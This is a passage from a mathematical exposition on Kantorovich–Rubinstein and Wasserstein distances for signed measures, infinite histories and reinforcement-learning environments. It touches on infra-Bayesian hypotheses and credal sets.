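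The simplest remedy is to compare only measures with equal totals, but this excludes the pairs with masses 1.6 and 0.4. Another is to require f(e) = 0 at some base point e, which rules out non-zero constants. We then move any surplus mass to e and make up any shortage from there. But extra mass at e adds nothing to the distance, so two different measures can be at distance zero. *A Lipschitz spaces view of infinitely wide shallow neural networks* (Bartolucci, Carioni and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by adding |σ(X)|, the difference in total mass.

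We can also restrict the test functions to values between −1 and 1, as in the bounded KR distance. *Homogenisation of dynamical optimal transport on periodic graphs* (Gladbach, Kopfer and colleagues, 2021) compares the resulting norm with the base-point norm on a compact space. The bounded norm is never larger than the base-point norm, which is at most 1 + max(1, D) times the bounded norm, where D is the largest distance in the space. On the interval from 0 to 1, D is 1, so the two norms differ by at most a factor of 2.

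Terjék extends the norm by adding a mass term. We split σ into a part ξ with total zero, which we can transport, and a remainder σ − ξ. The size of the remainder is its total variation norm, the sum of its positive and negative masses. (For the difference of two distributions, this is twice the total variation distance.) For each p from 1 to infinity, Terjék's norm is the smallest value of

(‖ξ‖ᵖ + ‖σ − ξ‖ᵖ_TV)^(1/p)

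over all choices of ξ. It is also the supremum of σ(f) over functions with (Lᑫ + Sᑫ)^(1/q) ≤ 1, where L is the Lipschitz constant of f, S is its largest absolute value, and 1/p + 1/q = 1. For p = 1 the condition is that L and S are both at most 1, which gives the bounded KR distance. In the limit p = ∞, the condition is L + S ≤ 1, which gives the bounded Lipschitz metric in Dudley's theorem. All these norms are within a factor of 2 of each other, because for two non-negative numbers, the sum is at most twice the maximum.

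### Moving mass or paying to destroy it

For p = 1, Terjék's formula gives the bounded norm as a transport cost. To turn m into m′, we can move mass at a cost per unit equal to the distance, or create or destroy it anywhere at a cost of 1 per unit. Moving a unit further than 2 is never worthwhile, since destroying it at one end and creating it at the other costs 2. So the bounded distance between point masses at x and y is the smaller of d(x, y) and 2.

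Suppose m is a mass of 1 at 0.2 and m′ is a mass of 0.6 at 0.5. The optimal plan moves 0.6 over a distance of 0.3 and destroys the remaining 0.4, for a total of 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.58. A test function with f(0.2) = 1 and f(0.5) = 0.7 confirms this, since it gives 1 − 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.58. Terjék proves that a plan is optimal exactly when some allowed f falls by the full distance along every move, equals 1 wherever the plan destroys mass, and equals −1 wherever it creates mass. Here f falls by 0.3 along the only move, and it equals 1 at 0.2, where the plan destroys mass.

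| Version of the norm | Distance between m and m′ |
|---|---|
| Bounded KR (p = 1) | 0.58 |
| Bounded Lipschitz (p = ∞) | 0.40 |
| Base point 0, plus difference in mass | 0.66 |
| Base point 1, plus difference in mass | 0.90 |

The last two rows differ because the surplus of 0.4 has to travel to the base point, which is farther away in the last row. Some applications may have a natural base point. Bartolucci and colleagues represent a neural network by a signed measure over the parameters of its neurons, and argue for using the point where all parameters are zero as the base point. A space of histories has no obvious candidate, but the bounded norm doesn't need a base point.

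The bounded norm also limits how much two pairs' values for the same payoff can differ. If f is 1-Lipschitz with values in [−1, 1], then m(f) + b and m′(f) + b′ differ by at most ‖m − m′‖ + |b − b′|.

### Convergence in norm without weak convergence

On the interval from 0 to 1, let

σₙ = √n (δ_{1/n} − δ₀).

This signed measure has mass √n at 1/n and −√n at 0. Turning one into the other means moving √n units over a distance of 1/n, so ‖σₙ‖ = 1/√n, which goes to zero. If the norm captured weak convergence, σₙ(f) would go to zero for every continuous f. But for f(x) = √x,

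σₙ(f) = √n (√(1/n) − 0) = 1

for every n. Bartolucci and colleagues give the same example with other powers, r^(−s)(δᵣ − δ₀) tested on |x|ˢ for any s between 0 and 1.

| n | Norm of σₙ | Positive mass of σₙ | Value on √x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 100 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 1 |

For two probability distributions, the expected values of √x differ by at most √W1. For a signed measure σ with total zero and positive mass P, the error from replacing √x by a Lipschitz function is up to P times as large, and the same proof gives

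|σ(√x)| ≤ √(P‖σ‖).

When P = 1, this is the earlier bound. For σₙ, the positive mass grows exactly as fast as the norm shrinks, so the bound is 1 for every n, and σₙ attains it.

A different ground metric wouldn't help. Under √|x − y|, the norm of σₙ is 1 for every n, so this sequence no longer converges to zero. But if we replace the factor √n with the fourth root of n, the norm again goes to zero, while the integral of the fourth root of x is 1 for every n.

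No distance gives the same convergent sequences of signed measures on this interval as weak convergence does. Suppose D did. For each fixed k, the measures k(δ_{1/n} − δ₀) converge weakly to 0 as n grows, because k(f(1/n) − f(0)) tends to 0 for every continuous f. So for each k we could choose an n with D(k(δ_{1/n} − δ₀), 0) < 1/k. The chosen measures would converge to 0 under D as k grows, and therefore weakly. But their total variation norms are 2k, which contradicts the uniform boundedness principle, since it implies that a weakly convergent sequence of signed measures on a compact space has bounded total variation norms.

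Conversely, on a compact space, weak convergence of signed measures implies convergence in the bounded KR norm. Weakly convergent signed measures have bounded total variation norms, so the Arzelà–Ascoli argument used for distributions applies.

### A sequence that ought to have a limit

A sequence is Cauchy if its terms get arbitrarily close to each other, and a space is complete if every Cauchy sequence in it has a limit. Signed measures on the interval from 0 to 1 are not complete under the norm. Consider the sums

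τ_N = (δ_{1/2} − δ₀) + (δ_{1/4} − δ₀) + … + (δ_{2^(−N)} − δ₀).

The k-th term has norm 2^(−k). The distance between τ_M and any later sum is therefore less than 2^(−M), and the sequence is Cauchy.

Suppose τ_N converged to a finite signed measure τ. Let fⱼ(x) = min(2ʲx, 1), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 2^(−j). Each fⱼ is Lipschitz, so τ(fⱼ) is the limit of τ_N(fⱼ) as N grows. The first j terms contribute 1 each, and the later ones contribute ½ + ¼ + … = 1 in total, so τ(fⱼ) = j + 1. But fⱼ takes values between 0 and 1, so τ(fⱼ) can't exceed the total variation norm of τ. That norm would then be larger than every j, which is impossible for a finite measure.

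Signed measures are incomplete under the KR norm on every infinite compact space, not just the interval. Gladbach and colleagues and Terjék both derive this from the open mapping theorem. Signed measures are complete under the total variation norm, and the KR norm is never larger. If they were also complete under the KR norm, the theorem would bound the total variation norm by a constant multiple of the KR norm. But an infinite compact space has a point x and a sequence of points xₙ ≠ x that converges to it, and δ_{xₙ} − δₓ has total variation norm 2 for every n while its KR norm goes to zero.

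### The completion and the dual space

We can complete the space by adding a limit for every Cauchy sequence, as the real numbers complete the rationals. On the interval from 0 to 1, let σ have total zero, and let F(t) be the mass that σ gives to the outcomes up to t. The norm of σ is then the area ∫|F(t)| dt, as for the difference between two cumulative distribution functions. F is bounded if σ is a finite measure, but in the completion F can be any function for which this area is finite. The corresponding element of the completion has the value −∫ f′(t)F(t) dt on a Lipschitz f. For the limit of τ_N, F equals −j between 2^(−j−1) and 2^(−j), so it is unbounded near 0, but the area is 1.

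A dipole is a multiple of δₓ − δ_y. Angrisani, Ascione and Manzo (2020), in *Atomic decomposition of finite signed measures on compacts of R^n*, prove that on the closure of a bounded open set in ordinary space, every element of the completion with total zero is an infinite sum of dipoles,

Σⱼ αⱼ (δ_{xⱼ} − δ_{yⱼ}) / |xⱼ − yⱼ|,

where the |αⱼ| have a finite sum. Each dipole without its coefficient has norm 1. The limit of τ_N has this form, with coefficients ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. For elements with a non-zero total, Angrisani and colleagues add point masses to the dipoles.

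These limits have well-defined values on Lipschitz functions but not on all continuous functions. For example, f(x) = 1/(1 + log₂(1/x)), with f(0) = 0, is continuous on the interval, but the terms of τ_N take the values ½, ⅓, ¼, … on f, and the sum of these values is infinite.

The dual space of a normed space consists of its continuous linear functions. Under the bounded KR norm on a compact space, these are exactly the integrals against Lipschitz functions. To prove this, Terjék takes a continuous linear function v and sets f(x) = v(δₓ). Continuity gives a constant C with |v(σ)| ≤ C‖σ‖, so |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C·d(x, y), and f is Lipschitz. By linearity, v(σ) = σ(f) for every finite combination of point masses. These combinations come arbitrarily close to every signed measure, so by continuity the equality holds for all signed measures. The completion has the same dual. Under weak convergence,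 the continuous linear functions are the integrals against all continuous functions, including √x, which is not Lipschitz near 0.

Whether the completion is a dual space depends on the ground metric. This matters because bounded sets in a dual space have a form of compactness. Hanin (1992), in *Kantorovich-Rubinstein norm and its application in the theory of Lipschitz spaces*, finds the exact conditions under which the completion is the dual of the "little" Lipschitz functions, whose slope |f(x) − f(y)|/d(x, y) goes to zero as x and y approach each other. The conditions fail on the interval with its ordinary distance, because only constants have this property there, but they hold for distances such as √|x − y|.

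In an example from Bartolucci and colleagues, compactness fails under the ordinary distance. The dipoles n(δ_{1/n} − δ₀) all have norm 1. If f is differentiable at 0, their values on f approach the slope f′(0). But suppose f(0) = 0 and f zigzags through the values 1, −1/3, 1/9 and so on at x = 1, 1/3, 1/9 and so on. Then f is Lipschitz with constant 2, and along n = 1, 3, 9, … the dipoles' values on f alternate between 1 and −1. We can build a similar zigzag for any subsequence, so no subsequence converges even when tested only on Lipschitz functions.

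### When the norm does capture weak convergence

Both problems arose from positive and negative masses that grow without limit and nearly cancel. On a compact space, if the total variation norms stay below some M, convergence in the KR norm is equivalent to weak convergence for signed measures too. To show that convergence in the norm implies weak convergence, Bartolucci and colleagues approximate continuous functions by Lipschitz ones, as in the proof for distributions, and the bound M keeps the error small. The converse again follows from the Arzelà–Ascoli argument.

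Non-negative measures need no separate bound on total variation. The constant function 1 is an allowed test function for the bounded KR norm, so if measures converge in this norm, their total masses converge too. The total mass of a non-negative measure is its total variation norm. Gladbach and colleagues therefore state without further conditions that the bounded norm captures weak convergence of non-negative measures on a compact space.

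Bounding the total variation also restores compactness. On a compact space, every sequence of signed measures with total variation norm at most M has a subsequence that converges in the KR norm. The pairs (m, b), where m is a non-negative measure with total mass at most M and b is between 0 and M, therefore form a compact set. For any continuous payoff f, m(f) + b attains its minimum on every non-empty closed subset of this set.

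On unbounded spaces we also have to control distant mass. Bartolucci and colleagues show that a bound on the p-th moment, for some p > 1, is enough for compactness in the base-point norm. The p-th moment is the integral of the p-th power of the distance from a fixed point. A bound on the first moment is not enough, and the beliefs that escape to infinity on the real line are a counterexample.

### The correction in infra-Bayesian theory

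When Kosoy and Appel set out the theory of these pairs in August 2020, they used the KR metric to define closeness for signed measures. They later replaced that definition with weak convergence and noted that this was the right concept. Their reasons for rejecting total variation still applied. In a follow-up, they wrote that the KR distance metrizes weak convergence on measures but not on signed measures.

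The mistake affected the surrounding space of signed measures more than the pairs. In an allowed pair, the negative mass of m is at most b. If a sequence of allowed pairs converges in the KR norm and in b, then the b terms are bounded, so the negative masses are too. The totals converge, so the positive masses are also bounded, and the measures converge weakly. A pair with measure σₙ needs b to be at least √n, so these pairs don't converge.

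However, the theory also uses linear functions on the whole space. It describes a hypothesis either as a set of pairs or by the values it gives to continuous payoffs, and uses separation theorems to recover the set from those values. Weak convergence suits this approach because it makes the continuous linear functions of m exactly those given by continuous payoffs. Under the KR norm, a payoff such as √x would not give a continuous function on the space.

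In the follow-up, Kosoy and Appel removed signed measures from the hypotheses by allowing payoffs to take any bounded real values. The pair (−0.3δₓ, 0.3) can now lower a value, because a payoff with f(x) = 2 gives the pair the value −0.3. The only pairs that never lower a value are (0, b) with b ≥ 0, so enlarging a hypothesis to its standard form adds only guaranteed utility. The measures in the standard form are all non-negative, and for these the bounded KR distance does metrize weak convergence. Kosoy and Appel list this among the advantages of the change, but their main reason was that operations for combining hypotheses work much better with the wider range of payoffs.

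## Beliefs about infinite histories and environments

To compare infra-Bayesian hypotheses, we need a ground metric on infinite histories. With the usual metric, W1 has an exact formula in terms of total variation distances over finite prefixes, and it equals the largest difference in expected discounted reward.

### The history metric

Let A be a finite set of actions and O a finite set of observations. At each step the agent takes an action and receives an observation. Choose a number γ between 0 and 1, and define the distance between two different histories as

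d(h, h′) = γ^t,

where t is the number of initial steps on which they agree. Histories that differ at the first step are at distance 1. With γ = 0.9, histories that agree for ten steps are at distance 0.35, and histories that agree for a hundred steps are at distance 0.00003.

If h agrees with h′ for s steps and h′ agrees with h″ for t steps, then h and h″ agree for at least min(s, t) steps. So d(h, h″) is at most the larger of d(h, h′) and d(h′, h″). This is stronger than the triangle inequality, and a metric with this property is called an ultrametric.

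The space of histories is compact because A and O are finite. Take any infinite sequence of histories. There are only finitely many possible first steps, so infinitely many of these histories share the same first step. Infinitely many of those also share the same second step, and so on. By picking one history at each stage, we get a subsequence whose members agree on more and more initial steps, so it converges to the history made up of those steps. If there were infinitely many possible observations, we could choose infinitely many histories whose first steps are all different. They would all be at distance 1 from each other, so no subsequence would converge.

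The earlier results for compact spaces therefore show that W1 metrizes weak convergence and that the set of all beliefs about histories is compact. Since no two histories are more than 1 apart, the bounded KR distance equals W1.

Weak convergence guarantees more here than it does for beliefs about a number, because every event that depends on finitely many steps is both open and closed. So if beliefs converge weakly, the probability of "heads on the tenth toss" converges too, but the probability of "heads on every toss" may not, because that event depends on infinitely many steps.

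### A formula in terms of prefixes

Let μ(s) be the probability under μ that the history starts with the finite sequence s. For each n, let TV_n be the total variation distance between the distributions of the n-step prefix under μ and ν. It is half the sum of |μ(s) − ν(s)| over all sequences s of n steps. Then

W1(μ, ν) = (1 − γ) Σ_{n≥1} γ^(n−1) TV_n.

The weights (1 − γ)γ^(n−1) add up to 1, so W1 is a weighted average of the TV_n. TV_n never decreases as n grows, since every event about the first n steps is also an event about the first n + 1 steps.

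To prove the formula, we first write the ground metric as a similar sum. Two histories that agree for exactly t steps have different n-step prefixes for n = t + 1, t + 2, and so on. The weights for these values of n add up to γ^t, which is the distance between the histories. If we average over a coupling of μ and ν, the expected distance is therefore

(1 − γ) Σ_{n≥1} γ^(n−1) · P(the n-step prefixes differ).

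To get an upper bound on W1, we want a coupling that keeps the two histories equal for as long as possible. Under any coupling, the probability that both histories start with s is at most min(μ(s), ν(s)). The sum of these minima over all s of length n is 1 − TV_n, so the length-n prefixes differ with probability at least TV_n. It is easy to find a coupling that reaches this bound for a single n, but the formula needs one coupling that reaches it for every n. Völlering (2016), in *On maximal agreement couplings*, proved that such a coupling always exists. Ernst, Kendall and colleagues (2017), in *MEXIT*, independently found the same construction.

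In the version by Ernst and colleagues, we build the coupling one step at a time.

1. After n steps, the two histories are still together at each prefix s with probability min(μ(s), ν(s)). Suppose that μ(s) ≤ ν(s). All of μ's probability at s is then together with ν's, and ν has an extra ν(s) − μ(s) there, whose partners have already gone elsewhere.
2. For each possible next step x, keep probability min(μ(sx), ν(sx)) together, where sx is s followed by x.
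3. Where μ(sx) is larger than ν(sx), the excess under μ has to separate now. Pair it with next steps that are likelier under ν.
4. The excess under ν over all next steps adds up to the newly separated probability plus the extra ν(s) − μ(s) from before, so there is exactly enough for both.

If μ(s) > ν(s), we swap the roles of the two beliefs. The resulting coupling has marginals μ and ν, and for every n, the n-step prefixes of the two histories differ with probability exactly TV_n. The expected distance under this coupling equals the right-hand side of the formula, so W1 is at most this amount.

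For the lower bound, we construct a 1-Lipschitz test function f. Let the reward rₙ(h) be 1 if the first n steps of the history h are more likely under μ than under ν, and 0 otherwise, and let f(h) = (1 − γ) Σ γ^(n−1) rₙ(h) be the discounted total. If two histories agree for t steps, their rewards are the same up to step t, and the later rewards can change f by at most γ^t, so f is 1-Lipschitz. The expected reward at step n is higher under μ than under ν by exactly TV_n, because the set of prefixes that are more likely under μ is the event whose probability differs most between the two beliefs. Hence μ(f) − ν(f) equals the right-hand side of the formula, and by the easy half of duality W1 is at least this amount.

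The formula is a special case of a known result. Kloeckner (2013), in *A geometric study of Wasserstein spaces*, proves a formula for the Wasserstein distances on every compact ultrametric space and gives infinite words over a finite alphabet as an example. His metric on words is ours multiplied by γ, because he counts the position of the first difference instead of the steps before it. Mémoli, Munk and colleagues (2021), in *The ultrametric Gromov-Wasserstein distance*, restate the result in terms of balls. For p = 1 it is

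W1(μ, ν) = ½ Σ_B (diam(B*) − diam(B)) |μ(B) − ν(B)|,

where B runs over all balls except the whole space and B* is the next larger ball. Here, the balls are the sets of histories that share a prefix. If A × O has at least two elements, the ball for an n-step prefix has diameter γⁿ and the next larger ball has diameter γ^(n−1). Summing over the prefixes of length n gives (1 − γ)γ^(n−1) TV_n, as above. This is also a case of the tree formula from the section on transport costs, which *Wasserstein distance and metric trees* (2021) credits to Evans and Matsen and extends to more general trees.

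The formula also gives simple bounds. For every n,

γ^(n−1) TV_n ≤ W1 ≤ TV_n + γⁿ.

The lower bound includes only the terms from n onwards. The upper bound replaces TV_k by TV_n for k up to n and by 1 for k above n. So a sequence of beliefs converges in W1 exactly when the probability of every finite prefix converges. The first 66 steps are enough to compute W1 to within 0.001 if γ = 0.9, and the first 688 are enough if γ = 0.99.

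### Forecasts that part late, and forecasts that part slowly

If two forecasts agree for T steps and then separate completely, TV_n is 0 up to T and 1 afterwards, so W1 = γ^T. The forecasters from the beginning separate a little more gradually. Both expect fair tosses for the first T = 1 billion steps, after which one expects only heads and the other expects more fair tosses. Their total variation distance k tosses later is 1 − 2^(−k), so their KR distance is γ^T/(2 − γ). For γ = 0.99, this distance has more than four million zeros after the decimal point. The disagreement matters only if γ is within about a billionth of 1.

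Another example compares a fair coin with a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6, each tossed forever. For one toss, the distance is TV_1 = 0.1. For two tosses, the shared probability is 0.25 for two heads, 0.24 for each mixed result and 0.16 for two tails. These add up to 0.89, so TV_2 = 1 − 0.89 = 0.11. For three tosses, TV_3 = 0.148. Ernst and colleagues work through the same example with heads and tails swapped.

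A simpler coupling matches the coins one toss at a time. Each pair of tosses then agrees with probability 0.9 regardless of earlier tosses, so the first three pairs all agree with probability 0.729 instead of 0.852.

| Tosses | TV_n: chance of separating, best coupling | Chance of separating, toss by toss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.148 | 0.271 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.65 |
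| 100 | 0.69 | nearly 1 |

The sequences agree for nine tosses on average under the toss-by-toss coupling, compared with nearly a hundred under the best coupling. The toss-by-toss coupling separates sequences that could have been paired with identical ones. For example, heads then tails has probability 0.25 under the fair coin and 0.24 under the biased one, so nearly all of this probability can stay together. In the best coupling, once we know that both sequences started with tails, the fair coin's next toss lands tails with probability only 0.4, because the fair coin's sequences that separated at the first toss mostly started with two tails.

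TV_n also limits how well any test can guess which coin produced n tosses. Ernst and colleagues show that the test's two error probabilities add up to at least 1 − TV_n, so the sum is at least 0.31 after 100 tosses. *Consistent estimation in subcritical birth-and-death processes* (2025) uses the same kind of coupling in continuous time to measure how close two conditioned versions of a population process are.

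For γ = 0.5, the first three terms of the formula give 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.11 + 0.125 × 0.148 = 0.096. The remaining terms bring W1 to 0.119. For γ = 0.99, longer prefixes get most of the weight, and W1 is 0.58.

| γ | W1 between the two coins |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.12 |
| 0.9 | 0.23 |
| 0.99 | 0.58 |
| 0.999 | 0.91 |

W1 tends to 1 as γ tends to 1. By the law of large numbers, we can distinguish the coins by the share of heads in a long enough history, so we can choose an n with TV_n as close to 1 as we like. W1 is at least γ^(n−1) TV_n, and for fixed n, γ^(n−1) tends to 1. The same happens with any two beliefs whose total variation distance over infinite histories is 1. How far W1 is from total variation therefore depends on γ, and a value very close to 1 brings back the problem that W1 was meant to solve.

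For a fair coin and a coin that lands heads with probability 0.501, W1 is only about 0.007 when γ = 0.99, because it takes hundreds of thousands of tosses to tell these coins apart with any confidence.

### Discounted reward

The test function in the proof was a discounted sum of rewards. Reinforcement learning uses such sums as utilities. Let the reward at step n be any number rₙ between 0 and 1 that depends on the first n steps of the history, and let

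U(h) = (1 − γ) Σ_{n≥1} γ^(n−1) rₙ(h).

The factor 1 − γ keeps U between 0 and 1. Every such U is 1-Lipschitz, for the same reason as before, and one of them reaches the supremum in the duality theorem. So W1(μ, ν) is the largest difference in expected discounted reward between μ and ν over all ways of assigning rewards.

Every 1-Lipschitz function on histories has this form, up to an added constant. Let f be 1-Lipschitz. No two histories are more than 1 apart, so we can shift f to take values between 0 and 1. At each step, we choose the largest allowed reward that keeps the discounted total from exceeding the smallest value f can still take. After n steps, f can vary by at most γⁿ over the possible continuations, and by induction the difference between f and the discounted total so far is always between 0 and γⁿ. This difference shrinks to zero, so the full discounted total equals f. For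 this ground metric, then, assuming a 1-Lipschitz utility is the same as assuming rewards between 0 and 1 with discount factor γ.

For the two coins, the reward that reaches the supremum is 1 at each step where the share of heads so far is above about 55%. With γ = 0.99, its expected discounted total is 0.58 higher under the biased coin. A simpler reward, 1 for each head, gives a difference of only 0.1 for every γ. W1 is a worst case over rewards, so a small W1 guarantees a small difference for all of them, but a large W1 doesn't imply a large difference for any particular agent.

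This is even clearer when two forecasters disagree only about the first observation. Suppose that each is certain of a different first observation and both expect identical fair coin flips afterwards. Then TV_n = 1 for every n, and W1 = 1. If the reward at each step depends only on the latest observation, their expected discounted rewards differ by at most 1 − γ, or 0.01 when γ = 0.99. The difference would be 1 for an agent that could win or lose a bet on the first observation, with the proceeds paid out forever.

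We could use a different ground metric for agents whose rewards don't depend on the past, the discounted share of steps on which two histories differ:

d₁(h, h′) = (1 − γ) Σ γ^(n−1), summed over the steps n where they differ.

The metric d₁ never exceeds d, and it is at least (1 − γ)d because it includes the first difference. The two metrics therefore have the same convergent sequences. Under d₁, the KR distance between the two coins is 0.1 for every γ. The toss-by-toss coupling gives an expected distance of 0.1, and a reward of 1 for each head gives the matching lower bound. But d₁ underestimates disagreement when an early observation can change the meaning of everything that follows. It also isn't an ultrametric, so the prefix formula doesn't apply.

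W1 gives a sharper bound on differences in value than total variation. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) study agents that can face almost any environment. They bound the difference in expected discounted reward over the next m steps by the total variation distance between the m-step prefixes. With geometric discounting, rewards after step m can add at most γ^m to the difference. For the coins with probabilities 0.5 and 0.501, with γ = 0.99, the best choice of m gives a bound of about 0.022, compared with 0.007 from W1. The total variation bound is still enough to show that the difference eventually vanishes, which is their aim.

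### Agents more patient than the metric

These guarantees assume that the agent and the metric use the same discount factor γ. If the agent instead uses a smaller factor β, its utility is still 1-Lipschitz, because when two histories agree for the first t steps, later rewards can change the utility by at most β^t, which is no more than γ^t. The bound still holds but is loose.

If β is larger than γ, the utility isn't Lipschitz with any constant. When two histories agree for t steps, after which one earns a reward of 1 forever and the other earns 0, their utilities differ by β^t and their distance is γ^t. The ratio (β/γ)^t grows without limit as t increases. With γ = 0.9 and β = 0.99, two forecasts that agree for 50 steps and then separate completely in this way are at distance 0.9^50, or about 0.005, but the agent's expected utilities under them differ by 0.99^50, or about 0.6.

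A weaker bound still holds. Let α = log β / log γ, which is between 0 and 1 and satisfies β^t = (γ^t)^α. The agent's utilities for two histories then differ by at most d(h, h′)^α. Averaging over an optimal coupling and using the concavity of x^α, we can bound the difference in expected utilities by W1^α. In the example, α is about 0.095 and (0.9^50)^α is 0.6, so the bound is exact. To be sure that the expected utilities differ by less than 0.01, the agent would need W1 to be below about 10^(−21).

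Convergence doesn't depend on γ, because beliefs converge under each of these metrics exactly when the probability of every finite prefix converges. If a learner's belief converges to the truth under γ = 0.9, its errors in expected utility also go to zero for an agent with β = 0.99.

We can also fit the metric to other ways of discounting. Leike and colleagues allow any non-negative weights with a finite sum. If we scale the weights w₁, w₂, … to add up to 1 and define the distance between histories as the total weight of the steps after their shared prefix, the same proof gives

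W1(μ, ν) = Σ_{n≥1} wₙ TV_n,

provided the weights never run out. With wₙ = 1/(n(n + 1)), histories that agree for t steps are at distance 1/(t + 1). Forecasts that agree for a billion steps and then separate completely are then a billionth apart, which is small but not negligible if the stakes are large.

No such metric helps an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward. Two histories can agree for as many steps as we like and then have long-run averages of 0 and 1, so this utility isn't continuous, and weak convergence doesn't guarantee that its expected value converges. This agent would notice a difference between the coins with probabilities 0.5 and 0.501, and between the two forecasters who agree for a billion tosses.

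### The distance between environments

So far, μ and ν have been beliefs about whole histories, including the agent's own actions. But a learner usually starts from hypotheses about its environment and then chooses how to act. An environment μ gives the probability μ(o | h, a) of each observation o after a finite history h and an action a. A policy π gives the probability π(a | h) of each action a after h. Together they produce a distribution μ^π over infinite histories. The probability of an n-step prefix is the product of its n action probabilities under π and its n observation probabilities under μ.

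To compare two environments, we take the largest KR distance over all policies:

D(μ, ν) = sup over π of W1(μ^π, ν^π).

D is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality. It is only a pseudometric, because it is zero if the environments differ only after histories that neither can produce under any policy. Allowing randomised policies doesn't increase the supremum. A randomised policy is a mixture of deterministic ones, and we can mix the transport plans in the same way, so the distance under the randomised policy is at most the average of the distances under the deterministic ones.

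D bounds the difference in optimal value. Let U be a discounted reward as above, and let V*(μ) be the supremum of its expected value under μ^π over all policies. For any policy π,

μ^π(U) ≤ ν^π(U) + W1(μ^π, ν^π) ≤ V*(ν) + D(μ, ν).

Taking the supremum over π on the left gives V*(μ) ≤ V*(ν) + D(μ, ν). By symmetry, the optimal values differ by at most D(μ, ν). As when acting on a wrong belief, an agent that follows the best policy for μ when the true environment is ν loses at most twice the distance, 2·D(μ, ν).

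Two environments can be at KR distance 0 under one policy and still have different optimal values. For example, suppose that in environments μ and ν the agent's first action determines all its rewards, and its observation is its reward. If the agent goes left, it receives ½ forever in both environments. If it goes right, it receives 1 forever in μ and 0 forever in ν. Under a policy that goes left, the two environments produce the same history, so the KR distance is 0. But the optimal value is 1 in μ and ½ in ν. Under a policy that goes right, the histories differ from the first step, so D(μ, ν) = 1.

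Adding a little randomness to the policy doesn't solve the problem. If the policy goes right with probability 0.01, the KR distance is 0.01, still far below the difference of ½ in optimal value. An agent that has gone left can never find out which environment it is in. If it could return to the start and go right later, the policy that does so at step k would separate the environments by γ^(k−1).

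For a fixed reward, we can bound the difference in optimal value using just two policies, one optimal for μ and one optimal for ν. If π is optimal for μ, the inequality above gives V*(μ) ≤ V*(ν) + W1(μ^π, ν^π). A policy optimal for ν gives the bound in the other direction. In the example, these are the policies that go right and left.

Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*, use a similar idea to decide when an agent should explore. Their algorithm, MERL, starts with a finite list of environments that includes the true one. At each decision, it considers every policy that is optimal for some environment on the list, and finds the policy and the two remaining environments for which the predictions of discounted reward differ most. If the difference is above a threshold, the agent follows that policy for a while and compares the reward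 it receives with the two predictions. MERL eventually removes environments that predict badly. If the difference is below the threshold, each of these policies has roughly the same value in all the remaining environments, so the agent can safely follow the best policy for any of them.

With high probability, MERL is near-optimal at all but roughly N log² N steps, for a fixed accuracy and discount factor. This guarantee doesn't protect the agent from irreversible mistakes, because it compares the agent's policy at each step with the best policy still available. An agent that went right in ν never earns anything, but it counts as optimal from the second step on because no policy could do better from there.

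For infinite classes of environments, Lattimore and colleagues replace N with the number of small balls needed to cover the class. This number is finite if the class is compact, and they show that without compactness no finite bound exists in general. The class of all environments with finite A and O is compact under D, because any sequence of environments has a subsequence along which the observation probabilities converge after every finite history. Only finitely many histories matter in the first n steps, and later steps contribute at most γⁿ to D under any policy, so the subsequence also converges in D.

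The number of balls, however, can be enormous. In a deterministic environment, the past actions fix each observation. With two actions and two observations, there are 254 sequences of one to seven actions, so there are 2^254 ways to choose the observations over the first seven steps. Any two environments with different choices produce different observations by the seventh step under some policy, so with γ = 0.9 they are at least 0.9^6 = 0.53 apart. A ball of radius ¼ can't contain both, so covering all environments takes at least 2^254 balls, or about 10^76. A learner that has to tell all these environments apart has no practical guarantee, so useful bounds need a much smaller class.

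### From one-step errors to distance

Computing D directly means searching over policies, but we can bound it by comparing the environments one step at a time. Suppose that after every finite history and action, the next observation's distributions under μ and ν are within ε of each other in total variation. Fix a policy and couple the two histories step by step. While they are together, they take the same action, and we can keep their observations equal with probability at least 1 − ε. They have therefore separated by step n with probability at most 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. Putting this into the formula and summing the geometric series gives

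D(μ, ν) ≤ ε / (1 − γ + γε).

This is less than ε/(1 − γ), so one-step errors grow by at most a factor of 1/(1 − γ), the effective length of the agent's horizon. With γ = 0.99 and one-step errors of 0.0001, the environments stay within 0.01 of each other under every policy.

The bound is exact when one observation is enough to reveal the difference. Suppose one environment always shows a green light, and the other shows a red light with probability ε at each step. A red light rules out the first environment, so TV_n is exactly 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the distance is 0.92. The two coins also differ by 0.1 at each toss, but their distance is 0.58 because no single toss rules out either coin.

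The converse fails, because two environments can be close in D while their one-step predictions differ completely after some histories. D is at most γ^T if the environments disagree only after step T, and at most p if they disagree only after an observation that has probability at most p under every policy. The second case matters to an agent that makes the rare observation, because the environments may then be as far apart as possible over the rest of its history.

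## Distances between sets of beliefs

An agent that can't justify exact probabilities can hold a set of distributions instead of just one. The KR distance extends to such sets, and for credal sets the extension has its own duality theorem.

### Beliefs valued by their worst case

Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, each red or black, and an agent knows only that at most 25 are red. The probability of drawing red could be anything up to 0.25, and the agent has no grounds for weighting some of these values over others. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight. The agent can represent it by the set C of all distributions that give red a probability of at most 0.25, and value a payoff f by its worst case over the set:

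h(f) = min over μ in C of μ(f).

A bet that pays 1 on red is then worth 0, and a bet that pays 1 on black is worth 0.75. Under any single distribution, the two values would add to 1. Worst-case values are not additive, because different distributions in the set can be worst for different bets. The worst-case value h(f) of a bet f still satisfies h(af + c) = a·h(f) + c for any constant c and any a ≥ 0.

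We can require a credal set to be closed and convex because adding all mixtures and limits leaves h unchanged. A mixture of distributions can't give f a lower value than every distribution in the mixture. According to *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), Isaac Levi's work helped establish sets of probabilities as representations of belief. Peter Walley's framework of coherent lower previsions, which are worst-case values like h(f), is a standard foundation for reasoning with imprecise probabilities.

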